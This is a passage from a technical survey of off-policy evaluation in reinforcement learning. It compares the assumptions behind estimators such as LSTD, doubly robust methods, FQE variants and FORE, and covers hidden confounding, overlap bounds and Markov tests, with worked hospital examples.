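The proof takes one line. When $f=Q^\pi$, the Bellman equation turns the term in brackets into the reward, so $L(w,Q^\pi)$ is exactly $1-\gamma$ times the error of the estimate. If $\mathcal W$ also contains the true ratio, the right-hand side is zero. So the guarantee needs two realisability assumptions but not completeness. Uehara and colleagues prove a similar result for a method that swaps the roles, selecting a Q-function and using density ratios as critics.

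The assumption about the critics matters more than the one about the weights. Take the two-state process with $\gamma=0.8$ and a reward of 0.01 in state 1, where the true ratio is $(0.4,1.6)$ and the true value is 0.01. Let $\mathcal W$ contain only multiples of $(1,2)$, which exclude the true ratio. If the critics are multiples of $(1,0)$, which include $Q^\pi$, the method picks $w=(0.4,0.8)$, which is wrong in state 2 but still gives exactly 0.01. If the critics are multiples of $(1,2)$, it picks $w=(2,4)$, which satisfies every balance condition tested but gives 0.05. A constant critic would have revealed the error, because a density ratio must average 1 over the data and these weights average 3.

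Adding critics makes such mistakes less likely but increases the variance. Uehara and colleagues show that the method becomes stepwise importance sampling when the class of critics over full histories is rich enough. In the mirror-image method, allowing every critic of bounded size brings back the squared Bellman error and its double-sampling problem.

The second assumption also explains why the method does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Foster and colleagues. In their construction, the density ratio is zero on unplanted states, so a class that contained the ratio for every process would need a separate function for every planted set. Assuming that a small class contains the ratio therefore rules out most of the hard processes. It is difficult to judge whether that is reasonable for a hospital, because clinicians may know how risk changes with blood glucose but have little basis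 for saying how much more often a new policy would bring patients into a given condition. The ratio has the advantage of not depending on the reward, so the same fitted ratio can be used to evaluate mortality, glucose control and cost.

### Least squares and an invertible matrix

If the weights and critics are both linear in the same features $\phi$, the two minimax methods coincide with least-squares temporal-difference estimation (LSTD). This is why the second choice of critics gave the same estimate as LSTD, 0.05. LSTD solves $A\theta=b$, where $A$ is the average of $\phi(s,a)\,(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\phi(s',\pi))^\top$ over the data and $b$ is the average of $r\,\phi(s,a)$.

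If $Q^\pi=\phi^\top\theta^*$, the Bellman equation implies $A\theta^*=b$. If $A$ is also invertible, $\theta^*$ is the only solution, so LSTD converges to it. LSTD therefore requires a linear Q-function and an invertible $A$, but not completeness.

Logs can support the second condition, since $A$ is an average over records, but estimating $A$ precisely enough can take many records. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.83$, each record contributes either −0.66 or 0.68, and the average is 0.01. With 1,000 records the standard error is 0.021, so the analyst cannot tell $A$ from zero. The analyst needs about 18,000 records to put $A$ two standard errors from zero.

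Coverage does not guarantee that $A$ is invertible. If an analyst uses the two Q-functions in Foster and colleagues' construction as features, the low-value and high-value families have the same $A$ and $b$. Both functions then solve the same equation, so $A$ cannot be invertible. The analyst could detect this problem by inspecting $A$, but could not detect misspecification that way. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.8$, $A$ is 0.1, which is safely invertible with enough data, yet the estimate is five times the true value.

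### What "doubly robust" means

A doubly robust estimator combines a fitted Q-function $q$ with fitted weights $w$:

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{DR}}=J_q(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_D\big[w(s,a)\,(r+\gamma q(s',\pi)-q(s,a))\big].$$

The first term is the value that $q$ implies, and the second uses the logged residuals to correct it. With unlimited data, the error is

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{DR}}-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_D\big[(w-w^\pi)\,(\mathcal T^\pi q-q)\big].$$

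The error is therefore zero if either function is exactly right, and the analyst need not know which one. This is what "either model may be wrong" means. The guarantee does not hold when both are wrong, as the two-state example shows.

| Weights | Q-function | Estimate (truth: 0.010) |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 (wrong) | None | 0.025 |
| None | LSTD solution (wrong) | 0.050 |
| True ratio | LSTD solution (wrong) | 0.010 |
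| All equal to 1 (wrong) | True Q-function | 0.010 |
| All equal to 1 (wrong) | LSTD solution (wrong) | 0.100 |

Combining the two wrong models gives an error of 0.09, larger than the 0.015 and 0.04 that they produce separately. But the error is an average of products, so halving both mistakes reduces it to 0.0225. If the errors in $w$ and $q$ each shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate for a sample average. This benefit requires both classes to be close to correct.

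An older version, from *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), uses the cumulative importance ratios $\rho_{0:t}=\rho_0\cdots\rho_t$. For one trajectory, with $\hat v(s)$ the average of $\hat q(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions and $\rho_{0:-1}=1$, the estimate is

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big[\rho_{0:t}\,r_t-\rho_{0:t}\,\hat q(s_t,a_t)+\rho_{0:t-1}\,\hat v(s_t)\big].$$

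If the logging probabilities are known, the weights are exact and $\hat q$ can be any function fitted on separate data. A good $\hat q$ reduces variance. In the coin-toss problem, using the true Q-function gives the right value on every trajectory. But in processes with substantial randomness, the variance remains exponential even when $\hat q$ is good.

### Learned models of the environment

An analyst can also fit the transition probabilities, simulate the target policy in the fitted model and average the total rewards of the simulated trajectories. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) identify two sources of bias in this estimate. If a state-action pair is missing from the data, the analyst has to guess what follows it. And if the true transition probabilities lie outside the model class, the estimate can converge to the wrong value.

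This is a stronger assumption than realisability of the Q-function, because each model determines a Q-function, so a correct model class yields a correct value class automatically. In return, the analyst can compare models fairly. A common held-out score is the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the next state that actually occurred. With $\hat P$ the fitted probabilities, its expected value is

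$$\mathbb E_D\big[-\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]=\text{entropy of the true transitions}+\mathbb E_D\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,\hat P)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\hat P$ is from the true $P$. Unlike the noise term in squared TD error, the entropy term is the same for every model, so the double-sampling problem does not arise. The analyst can therefore find the best candidate model, but cannot tell whether it is good enough, because the entropy is unknown.

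Hanna and colleagues bound the error of a model-based estimate over $H$ steps by

$$2\sqrt2\,H\,r_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_0+\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\mathbb E_D\big[\rho_{0:t}\,\epsilon(s_t,a_t)\big]},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_0$ is the KL divergence for the starting state and $\epsilon(s,a)$ is the one for transitions from $(s,a)$. The importance ratios reappear because a modelling error matters only to the extent that the target policy encounters it. With 20 steps and rewards of at most 1, guaranteeing an error below 1 requires the sum under the root to be less than about 0.0003. Hanna and colleagues found the bound too loose for correcting estimates and use it only to identify situations where the bias is likely to be large.

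### Changing the weights in FQE

Lars van der Laan and Nathan Kallus have recently proposed two methods that use repeated fitting but do not require Bellman completeness. The first is fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) with the density-ratio weights that stabilised the two-state example. The weights can come from the target policy's long-run (stationary) distribution, as in stationary-weighted FQE, or from an occupancy with its own discount factor $\beta$.

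*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* proves that with exact weights and any $\beta$ between $\gamma^2$ and 1, each round shrinks the distance to the method's limit by a factor of at most $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$. The distance from that limit to $Q^\pi$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta}$$

times the distance from $Q^\pi$ to the nearest function in the class. At $\gamma=0.95$, this multiplier is about 39 for $\beta=\gamma$ and approaches 20 as $\beta$ approaches 1, the stationary case. Unweighted FQE has no such limit on amplification. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.8$, weighting with $\beta=\gamma$ lowers state 1's share of the regression from one half to one tenth. The estimated values change from $(0.05,0.10)$ to $(0.0015,0.0030)$, and the worst error falls from 15 times the best achievable error to 1.3 times. The estimate of $J(\pi)$ is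 still off by 0.0085, because the class contains no correct function.

The guarantee requires a bounded density ratio and a convex function class, one that contains every weighted average of its members. Ordinary neural networks of fixed size do not form such a class. Without completeness, the weights must also estimate the density ratio accurately, because their error enters the bound multiplied by the part of the Bellman update that the function class cannot represent. Completeness would make that part zero. Minimax methods for estimating the ratio bring back an assumption about critics.

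### Fitting the ratio without critics

The second proposal, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), estimates the ratio by repeated fitting. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) derives the update for each fit from the balance condition for density ratios.

1. Give every logged pair $x_i=(s_i,a_i)$ a weight of 1.
2. Pair each logged next state with an action drawn from the target policy. Call the result $x_i^+$, and let it carry the weight of the record it came from.
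3. Mix these successor pairs, with a total share of $\gamma$, with the target policy's starting pairs, with a share of $1-\gamma$.
4. Fit the ratio of this mixture to the logged data. With weights $w_k$ and $\bar h_0$ the average of $h$ over starting pairs, choose the function $h$ in the class that minimises

$$\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{h(x_i)}\Big)-(1-\gamma)\,\bar h_0-\gamma\,\frac{\sum_i w_k(x_i)\,h(x_i^+)}{\sum_i w_k(x_i)}.$$

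5. Set the new weights proportional to $e^{h}$, with an average of 1, and return to step 2.

When the ratio is unrestricted, one round solves the two-state example at $\gamma=0.8$. All successors are in state 2, so the mixture puts shares of 0.2 on state 1 and 0.8 on state 2. Dividing these by the data's share of one half in each state gives the ratio $(0.4,1.6)$.

FORE avoids assuming completeness because both parts of each round use the same measure of distance, the KL divergence. Moving two distributions through the same transitions cannot increase the divergence between them, and mixing both with the same starting distribution reduces it to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. The fit in step 4 then cannot move the weights further from the true ratio if the class contains that ratio. If the class only approximates it, the remaining error is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the approximation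 error.

FORE therefore requires realisability of the density ratio, coverage of the starting and successor pairs, and a bounded, convex class of log-ratios. The ratio must also be positive wherever there are data, which is a problem for deterministic policies. In the coin-toss problem, the ratio is zero on action B. The analyst there can discard the records of B, but a hospital does not know which patient conditions the new policy would never produce, so it cannot easily discard them. van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that the ratio may be harder to estimate than the value function when policies are near-deterministic or data are high-dimensional.

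Their experiments illustrate the mechanism under favourable conditions. In a seven-state process, unweighted FQE multiplied its error by 2.103 each round, even though its function class contained the true value function. With FORE's weights, the factor was 0.801. They also compared root-mean-square errors in the estimated value in a continuous task with 10,000 transitions.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
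| Unweighted FQE | 41,800 |
| FORE, reweighting rewards directly | 0.428 |
| Minimax weights, reweighting rewards directly | 0.319 |
| FQE with FORE's weights | 0.052 |
| Minimax Q-function method | 0.025 |

The older minimax method had the lowest error, and FORE had the most accurate ratio but not the most accurate value among the methods that reweight rewards. The researchers included the true log-ratio in the ratio class and the true Q-function in the value class, so the comparison provides little evidence about misspecified problems.

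When coverage fails, a variant of FORE stops counting reward at the first uncovered state-action pair. With non-negative rewards, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value. The method also estimates the fraction of the occupancy it removes, which is the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the time of the first uncovered pair. At $\gamma=0.95$, a policy that always leaves the data at step 10 loses about 60% of its occupancy. The variant needs a classifier to recognise uncovered pairs, and the classifier class must work for every ratio the algorithm might evaluate. Van der Laan and Kallus describe this condition as similar in spirit to completeness.

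### Do confidence intervals cover the error?

A bootstrap interval, computed from resampled data, reflects only sampling variation. If the estimate converges to a wrong value, the interval narrows around that value.

In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.8$, more data make an analyst who uses LSTD more confident in a wrong estimate. If exactly half of the records start in each state, the 95% bootstrap interval runs from about 0.033 to 0.094 with 1,000 records, from 0.043 to 0.059 with 10,000 and from 0.048 to 0.053 with 100,000. The true value is 0.01, which is below all three intervals.

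Hanna and colleagues saw the same convergence in a simulated task where a point mass moves around cliffs. The true dynamics were linear, but one of their models used constant, squared and cubed terms and left out the linear ones. The bootstrapped lower bound from this model quickly settled well below the true value. This underestimate was safe, but they warn that a model biased upwards would make the method unsafe. The weighted doubly robust estimator, whose bias disappears with more data, avoided this problem, but with the wrong model its bound was worse than that of plain weighted importance sampling until the dataset was larger.

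Bootstrap intervals also have no finite-sample guarantee, even when the model is correct. Strict intervals have one, but *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* notes that they are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead.

A different approach considers every Q-function that the data have not ruled out, known as the version space. The lower bound is the smallest value that any of these functions implies:

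$$\underline J=\min\big\{J_f(\pi):\ f\in\mathcal F,\ f\text{ violates the tested Bellman conditions by at most }\varepsilon\big\}.$$

If $Q^\pi$ is in the class and $\varepsilon$ allows for sampling noise, $Q^\pi$ is among the remaining functions, so the minimum cannot exceed $J(\pi)$. If $Q^\pi$ is outside the class, it is not among those functions, and the minimum may exceed $J(\pi)$. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) builds intervals of this type and states that they provably hold only if the true Q-function is in the chosen function space.

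In the two-state example with the class $(\theta,2\theta)$, suppose the only test weights the residuals by the features, as LSTD does, with tolerance $\varepsilon=0.001$. The functions that pass imply values between 0.04 and 0.06, so the supposed lower bound is four times the true value of 0.01. Testing the average residual in each state separately is stricter, and the interval then changes with the tolerance as follows.

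| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Interval for $J(\pi)$ (truth: 0.010) |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | −0.050 to 0.017 |
| 0.005 | −0.025 to 0 |
| 0.0025 | −0.0125 to −0.0083 |
| 0.002 | −0.010 only |
| Below 0.002 | No function remains |

If the version space is empty, the class or another assumption is wrong. Just before the version space becomes empty, the interval is at its narrowest and excludes the true value. An analyst with slightly too little data to refute the class would therefore report a very precise wrong answer.

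Assuming a limit on how steeply the Q-function can change between nearby state-action pairs gives much tighter bounds when the assumption holds. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* uses this approach. Its relative lower bound rose from −0.131 to 0.850 across the six sample sizes where the importance-sampling bound stayed near zero. However, the analyst has to supply the limit. If the true function is steeper, for example around a dose at which a drug becomes toxic, the lower bound may be too high.

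### The assumptions side by side

All of the methods in the table also require that there is no hidden confounding.

| Method | What must hold | What the logs can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, including capped lower bounds | Correct logging probabilities. The point estimate also needs coverage of the target policy's actions. | Recorded randomisation settles the probabilities. Otherwise held-out actions can rank estimates of them but cannot confirm the best one. |
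| Minimax density ratio | The critic class contains the Q-function, and the ratio class contains the density ratio. | Cannot confirm either. If the critics are adequate, a small worst violation shows that the weights are too. |
| LSTD | The Q-function is linear in the features, and the matrix $A$ is invertible. | Can confirm invertibility with enough records. Cannot confirm linearity. |
| Doubly robust with fitted weights | Either the density ratio or the Q-function is exactly right. | Cannot confirm either. Can refute particular fits. |
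| Learned dynamics model | The model class contains the true transition probabilities, and the data cover the target policy. | Can rank models by held-out likelihood. Cannot confirm the best one. |
| Occupancy-weighted FQE | A convex class contains the Q-function, the weights are accurate, and the density ratio is bounded. | Cannot confirm the class. Can refute weights that violate a balance condition. |
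| FORE | The ratio class contains the density ratio, which is positive wherever there are data, and coverage holds. | Cannot confirm the class. Can reveal logged actions that the target policy never takes. |
| Bootstrap interval | The underlying estimator converges to the true value. | Can measure sampling variation only. |
| Version-space interval | The class contains the Q-function. | Can refute if no function remains. Cannot confirm. |

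## Which assumptions about the data themselves cannot be checked?

Unlimited records and an unrestricted function class would eliminate sampling error and misspecification. The estimate could still be wrong if the log lacks actions that the target policy takes, if clinicians acted on information they did not record, or if the recorded state omits something that affects what happens next.

### Actions missing from the log

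Statisticians use the name overlap for importance sampling's requirement that $\pi_D(a\mid s)>0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid s)>0$.

Suppose 80% of patients arrive with a glucose reading of 200 mg/dL and 20% with a reading of 300. Each receives a standard or a high dose of insulin, and the reward is 1 if the next reading is in range. The log contains the following success rates.

| Reading | Standard dose | High dose |
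|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 0.50 | No records |

The target policy gives the standard dose at 200 and the high dose at 300. If $q$ is the unknown success rate of the high dose at 300, the policy's value is $0.64+0.2q$, which is 0.82 if $q=0.9$ and 0.66 if $q=0.1$. Giving everyone the standard dose has a value of 0.74 in both cases, so the better choice depends on $q$. But no record depends on $q$, so the log is the same in both cases and collecting more records would not help. In the finite examples behind the impossibility theorems, by contrast, states would eventually repeat and we could learn the answer.

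A fitted function still returns an estimate. A class that models the success rate as a baseline plus an effect of the reading plus an effect of the dose fits the three logged rates exactly. Since the high dose lowers success by 0.05 at 200, the fit assumes the same at 300, which gives $q=0.45$ and a policy value of 0.73. The analyst would reject the new policy based on patients who did not need the larger dose. A class that also lets the effect of the dose depend on the reading fits the log equally well with any $q$.

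The simpler class satisfies realisability only if $q$ is exactly 0.45. An analyst who assumes realisability is therefore assuming this value for the missing success rate, and no held-out record can contradict it. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call such extrapolation a "strong and unverifiable assumption". With a neural network, the extrapolated rate depends on details such as the starting weights and the regularisation.

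Over many steps, the guess also affects value estimates for states with plenty of data, because the targets in fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) include the estimated value of the next action. If the target policy is certain to reach a state-action pair missing from the data in five steps, an error of 1 in that pair's value causes an error of 0.77 in the current estimate at $\gamma=0.95$.

### Bounds where overlap fails

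The analyst can avoid guessing $q$ by reporting the range of policy values consistent with every possible $q$. Since $q$ is a success rate, it lies between 0 and 1, so the policy's value lies between 0.64 and 0.84. The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind, which assume only that outcomes have known limits. They are often too wide to settle a decision, as they are here.

Khan and colleagues narrow them for one-step problems by assuming that similar patients respond similarly. For a given action, the expected outcome $\mu(x)$ may change by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$ between patients. An uncovered patient $x$ then has an expected outcome of at least

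$$\max_{j}\big\{\hat\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\big\},$$

where $j$ runs over the patients for whom the log covers the action. The upper bound is the smallest value of $\hat\mu(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)$. In the example, the nearest patients with records of the high dose are 100 mg/dL away and have a success rate of 0.75.

| Largest change per mg/dL ($L$) | Range for the target policy's value |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
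| 0.002 | 0.75 to 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| No limit | 0.64 to 0.84 |

The new policy is guaranteed to beat the standard dose only if $L$ is below 0.0025. Success under the standard dose falls by 0.003 per mg/dL, so the analyst would have to argue that the response to the high dose is less steep. Khan and colleagues recommend working backwards like this, from the conclusion needed for a decision to the values of $L$ that would support it, instead of fixing $L$ in advance.

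They tested the bounds on an hour of visits to a Yahoo news page where featured articles had been chosen at random. They simulated a log from a less random policy, then evaluated policies that sometimes showed articles the logging policy would have withheld. With $L=1$, the range was 73.5% narrower than Manski's when 16.8% of visits lacked overlap, and 91.5% narrower when 4.3% did. Estimates that relied on extrapolation alone were too high.

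An analyst can learn from the records that $L$ is too small, but may need many of them. In a second experiment, on a classification dataset recast as a decision problem, the fitted function broke the limit $L=2$ in 0.5% of runs with 5,000 samples and in 89% of runs with 10,000. The analyst cannot confirm from the records that $L$ is large enough, because the outcome may change faster where there are no data. Choosing $L$ therefore requires knowledge of the problem, as does choosing the distance measure, which determines which patients count as similar.

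### Information that clinicians used but did not record

Hidden confounding is likely in hospital records because clinicians rely on what they see and what patients tell them, and much of this never enters the electronic record (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020, *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*). For instance, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also makes the patient more likely to die.

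Consider patients whose records look identical. Half are severely ill, which the clinicians can see at the bedside but do not write down.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that clinicians treat | 90% | 10% |
| Survival if treated | 60% | 95% |
| Survival if untreated | 40% | 90% |

Treatment helps both groups. Treating everyone would give a survival rate of 77.5%, and treating no one would give 65%. But 90% of the treated patients in the log are severe cases, so only 63.5% of treated patients survive, against 85% of untreated ones. Judging the two policies by these logged rates would therefore wrongly favour treating no one.

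Switching estimators does not help. Half of all patients receive treatment, so importance sampling gives every treated record a weight of 2 and arrives at 63.5%. An unrestricted Q-function gives the same figure, and so does a doubly robust combination of the two. The figure also predicts held-out records correctly, because they come from the same clinicians. More data would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) notes that only randomised logging would remove the problem by design.

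Small biases can accumulate over a sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues describe a process in which a hidden coin toss alone determines success, so every policy succeeds half of the time. Suppose that the coin also slightly affects which action is chosen at each of 20 steps, so that the chance of action 1 is 52.3% in episodes that will succeed and 47.7% in those that will fail. Then 86% of the episodes that contain only action 1 succeed, compared with 14% of those that contain only action 0. Even with unlimited data, importance sampling would therefore strongly favour an action that has no effect.

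### Sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding

Without any limit on the hidden variable's influence, the data say little about the target policy's value. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit and computes the range of values compatible with it. A common version, the marginal sensitivity model, compares the odds of an action given the full information $(s,u)$ with its odds given the recorded state alone:

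$$\frac1\Lambda\ \le\ \frac{\pi_D(a\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_D(a\mid s,u))}{\pi_D(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_D(a\mid s))}\ \le\ \Lambda.$$

$\Lambda=1$ means no hidden confounding. In the survival example, the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 1 but the odds for severe cases are 9 to 1, so $\Lambda$ is 9.

The lowest average outcome compatible with the limit is $\alpha$ times the observed average plus $1-\alpha$ times the average among the worst $1/(1+\Lambda)$ share of outcomes, where $\alpha=p+(1-p)/\Lambda$ and $p$ is the recorded probability of the action. At $\Lambda=2$ this share is the worst third. More than a third of treated patients died, so the average among the worst third is zero and the lower bound is $0.75\times63.5\%=47.6\%$. The upper bound uses the best third instead.

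| Assumed $\Lambda$ | Survival if everyone is treated (truth: 77.5%) | Survival if no one is treated (truth: 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 85% |
| 2 | 47.6% to 72.6% | 77.5% to 88.8% |
| 3 | 42.3% to 75.7% | 70% to 90% |
| 9 | 35.3% to 79.7% | 47.2% to 91.7% |

The ranges do not overlap at $\Lambda=2$, so the wrong ranking appears robust to hidden confounding, but they begin to overlap at about $\Lambda=2.4$. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says that an estimate with a narrow range is trustworthy despite the confounding. This is true only if the confounding is within the assumed limit.

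Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, stress that such limits are "untestable from observational data". They describe the common practice of choosing a limit by comparison with a recorded variable. If smoking has an effective $\Lambda$ of 1.5, an expert who doubts that any unrecorded variable has twice the explanatory power of smoking might set the limit at 3. In the survival example, the expert would have to know that bedside severity matters far more than that.

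For long sequences of decisions, the range becomes useless unless the analyst also restricts how the hidden variable behaves over time. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, assume that past actions do not influence it. They search over every density ratio compatible with both the log and the limit on the odds. The resulting bounds are sharp, meaning that each value in the range could come from some process compatible with the assumptions. But the search is a hard optimisation problem, and they demonstrate it only on very small state spaces, such as a three-by-three grid. They recommend using the results to inform further data collection or a randomised trial, not as a substitute for a trial.

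Namkoong and colleagues instead assume that hidden information affects only one known decision. In a sepsis simulator, they let it influence the initial choice about antibiotics and assumed that staff followed recorded measurements afterwards. They then asked how much confounding would make the ranges for giving and withholding antibiotics overlap. The ranges overlapped at a limit of 1.75 under a simple bound that rescales the importance weights, and at 5.6 under their tighter bound. Their limit, $\Gamma$, applies to the ratio of the odds under two values of the hidden variable. In the survival example $\Gamma$ would be 81, where $\Lambda$ is 9, so an analyst cannot reuse a plausible value from one method in the other.

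Bruns-Smith and Zhou extend the approach to large state spaces with a robust version of FQE. In each round, it replaces the average target with the worst-case average described above. The hidden variable may affect every decision, but its next value must not depend on its current value or on earlier states and actions. In a simple linear example, the gap between the ordinary and worst-case values grows only logarithmically with $\Lambda$, but it grows linearly with the horizon if disturbances die out and exponentially if they build up.

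They applied the method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, with a reward of 1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. Ordinary fitted-Q learning produced a policy with a strongly positive estimated value for most patients. At $\Lambda=2$, the same policy's average worst-case value was slightly negative, so the data were consistent with the policy doing more harm than good. At $\Lambda=3$, worst-case values were mostly negative even for policies that the method had optimised for the worst case.

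### Is the recorded state enough?

FQE can pool records of the same state only if the Markov property holds. Suppose the state contains a patient's glucose reading but not the previous dose. A new dose succeeds 90% of the time if no earlier insulin is active and 30% of the time if some is. Clinicians know this and give only 10% of the logged doses while earlier insulin is active, so the average success rate in the log is 84%. A target policy that depends only on the reading might give half of its doses while earlier insulin is active. Its true success rate would be 60%, but FQE would still use 84%.

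Here the log contains evidence that the Markov property fails, because the previous dose helps to predict the outcome. *Inference for Functional Data under Markov Constraints* (2026) contrasts this property, a conditional independence claim that data can refute, with smoothness, which is generally not testable.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test for sequential decisions.

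1. Train a forward model to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Train a backward model to predict the previous state and action from the current ones.
3. On trajectories held out from training, multiply the errors of the forward model by the errors of the backward model at an earlier time. If the state is sufficient, the product averages zero.
4. Repeat this for several time gaps and for many random sine and cosine transformations of the variables, which can reveal dependence that ordinary correlation misses.
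5. Reject the Markov property if the largest average product exceeds a threshold obtained by simulation.

The test is doubly robust, meaning that if the Markov property holds, the product averages zero when either model is correct. If the test rejects the Markov property, the analyst can add the previous time step to the state and test again.

Shi and colleagues applied this procedure to hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. The state contained glucose, food and exercise. With one, two, three and four hours of history, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they chose four hours at their threshold of 0.01. At a threshold of 0.1, the test would have rejected four hours too. A policy learned with four hours of history also had the highest estimated value among ten alternatives, but that estimate came from FQE, which also relies on a sufficient state.

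If a test does not reject the hypothesis that the state is sufficient, the state may still be insufficient. In a simulated game, the player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears the correct side 70% of the time. No finite number of past sounds makes the state sufficient. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the test detected this insufficiency more than half of the time in almost all settings, but it missed it more often with fewer trajectories or more history in the state. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that conditional independence is much harder to test when the conditioning variables are continuous, and that each added time step brings more of these variables.

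The test also assumes that the behaviour policy stays fixed and uses only the current state, and that both prediction models become accurate quickly enough as data accumulate. Clinicians who act on what they remember from the previous shift violate the assumption about the policy. The accuracy requirement is another assumption about function classes. The choice of time step also matters, which is a recurring problem in sepsis research.

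Importance sampling does not pool records by state, so it applies directly when the state is only partly observed, as Jiang and Xie note. But it needs the correct probability of each action given everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, so hidden confounding can still bias its estimates.

### Is the problem in the data or in the function class?

An incomplete state and a misspecified function class can produce the same fit. In the repeated-dose example, FQE uses 84% whether the database lacks the previous dose or records it but the function class ignores it. A richer class solves the problem only in the second case.

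Misspecification can also look like a failure of the Markov property. Suppose the expected next reading is a curved function of the current one, but the analyst fits a straight line. The errors will be largest at extreme readings. Patients with extreme readings now often had them an hour ago, so the earlier reading predicts the errors even if the current one contains everything relevant. Adding history to the state would then improve the fit without correcting the mistaken assumption of a straight line.

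Missing overlap can look like a tuning problem, because two networks may make the same predictions for every logged action but give different estimates of the target policy's value. If a trial later showed that $q$ was 0.9 in the insulin example, the analyst could blame the missing records or the class, which required the dose effect to be the same for everyone. Both explanations would be correct, because the class was wrong and the error could not be detected from the log.

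Hidden confounding may be undetectable in the logged data. Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that with a memoryless confounder, the recorded transitions still satisfy the Markov property but have the wrong probabilities. The state therefore passes a test of the Markov property, and FQE can satisfy the Bellman equation perfectly on the log. A persistent confounder is easier to detect because earlier actions carry information about it, and in the hidden-coin example those actions predict success. But if the test rejected the Markov property, the analyst could not tell from that result whether the cause was a hidden confounder, a recorded variable missing from the state or a poor prediction model.

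If a hospital stopped treating the patients in the survival example, 65% would survive instead of the predicted 85%. A larger network would not have prevented this error, because 85% is the correct average for untreated patients in the log, but the error would look like the result of a badly fitted model. Sensitivity analysis would not account for misspecification. Robust FQE assumes coverage and approximate Bellman completeness, so with a poor function class the true value can fall outside its range even when $\Lambda$ is right.

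## Which checks can reveal part of a failure?

Analysts can use logs to show that a particular value function is wrong, but not to prove that a function class is right. They usually have several value functions to compare, because each choice of features, network size or training length gives a different one. A selector is an algorithm that picks one of these candidates using held-out records. Three recent selectors avoid the double-sampling problem without a separately chosen helper class, because they build their tests from the candidates.

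### Tests built from the candidates

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, introduced the Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), which compares candidates two at a time.

1. Round every candidate's values to a grid.
2. For two candidates $f_i$ and $f_j$, put state-action pairs in the same group if they have the same rounded value under $f_i$ and also under $f_j$.
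3. Within each group, average the one-sample targets $r+\gamma f_i(s',\pi)$. Call the resulting function $\mathcal T_{ij}f_i$.
4. Give $f_i$ the loss $\max_j\lVert f_i-\mathcal T_{ij}f_i\rVert_D$, its largest distance from these averages over all opponents $j$.
5. Choose the candidate with the smallest loss.

If either member of the pair is the true Q-function, then that function is constant on each group, apart from rounding. On such functions, the averaged update shrinks the largest difference between two functions by a factor of $\gamma$, so only the true function stays unchanged. The method therefore does not need Bellman completeness. Comparing only two candidates at a time keeps the groups large enough to average over. With 20 grid levels, two candidates produce at most 400 groups, while ten could produce $10^{13}$.

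Xie and Jiang designed the method for the optimal policy's Q-function, and a later variant handles a given target policy. According to *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), if the true function is among the candidates and the data are unlimited and include every state-action pair, the only candidate with zero loss is the true function.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replaced the groups with least-squares temporal-difference estimation (LSTD). Their LSTD-Tournament treats two candidates as the features of a linear class, which contains the true function if either candidate is correct. Write $\delta_i=f_i(s,a)-r-\gamma f_i(s',\pi)$ for a candidate's TD error. The loss is

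$$\max_k\big|\mathbb E_D[f_k(s,a)\,\delta_i]\big|,$$

so the candidates serve as one another's critics. The TD error is not squared, and its noise averages out.

Pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), from van der Laan and colleagues, uses the differences $h_{ij}=f_i-f_j$ as critics instead. When $f_j$ is the true function, the difference is exactly the error in $f_i$, which makes it a good critic for exposing that error. The loss is

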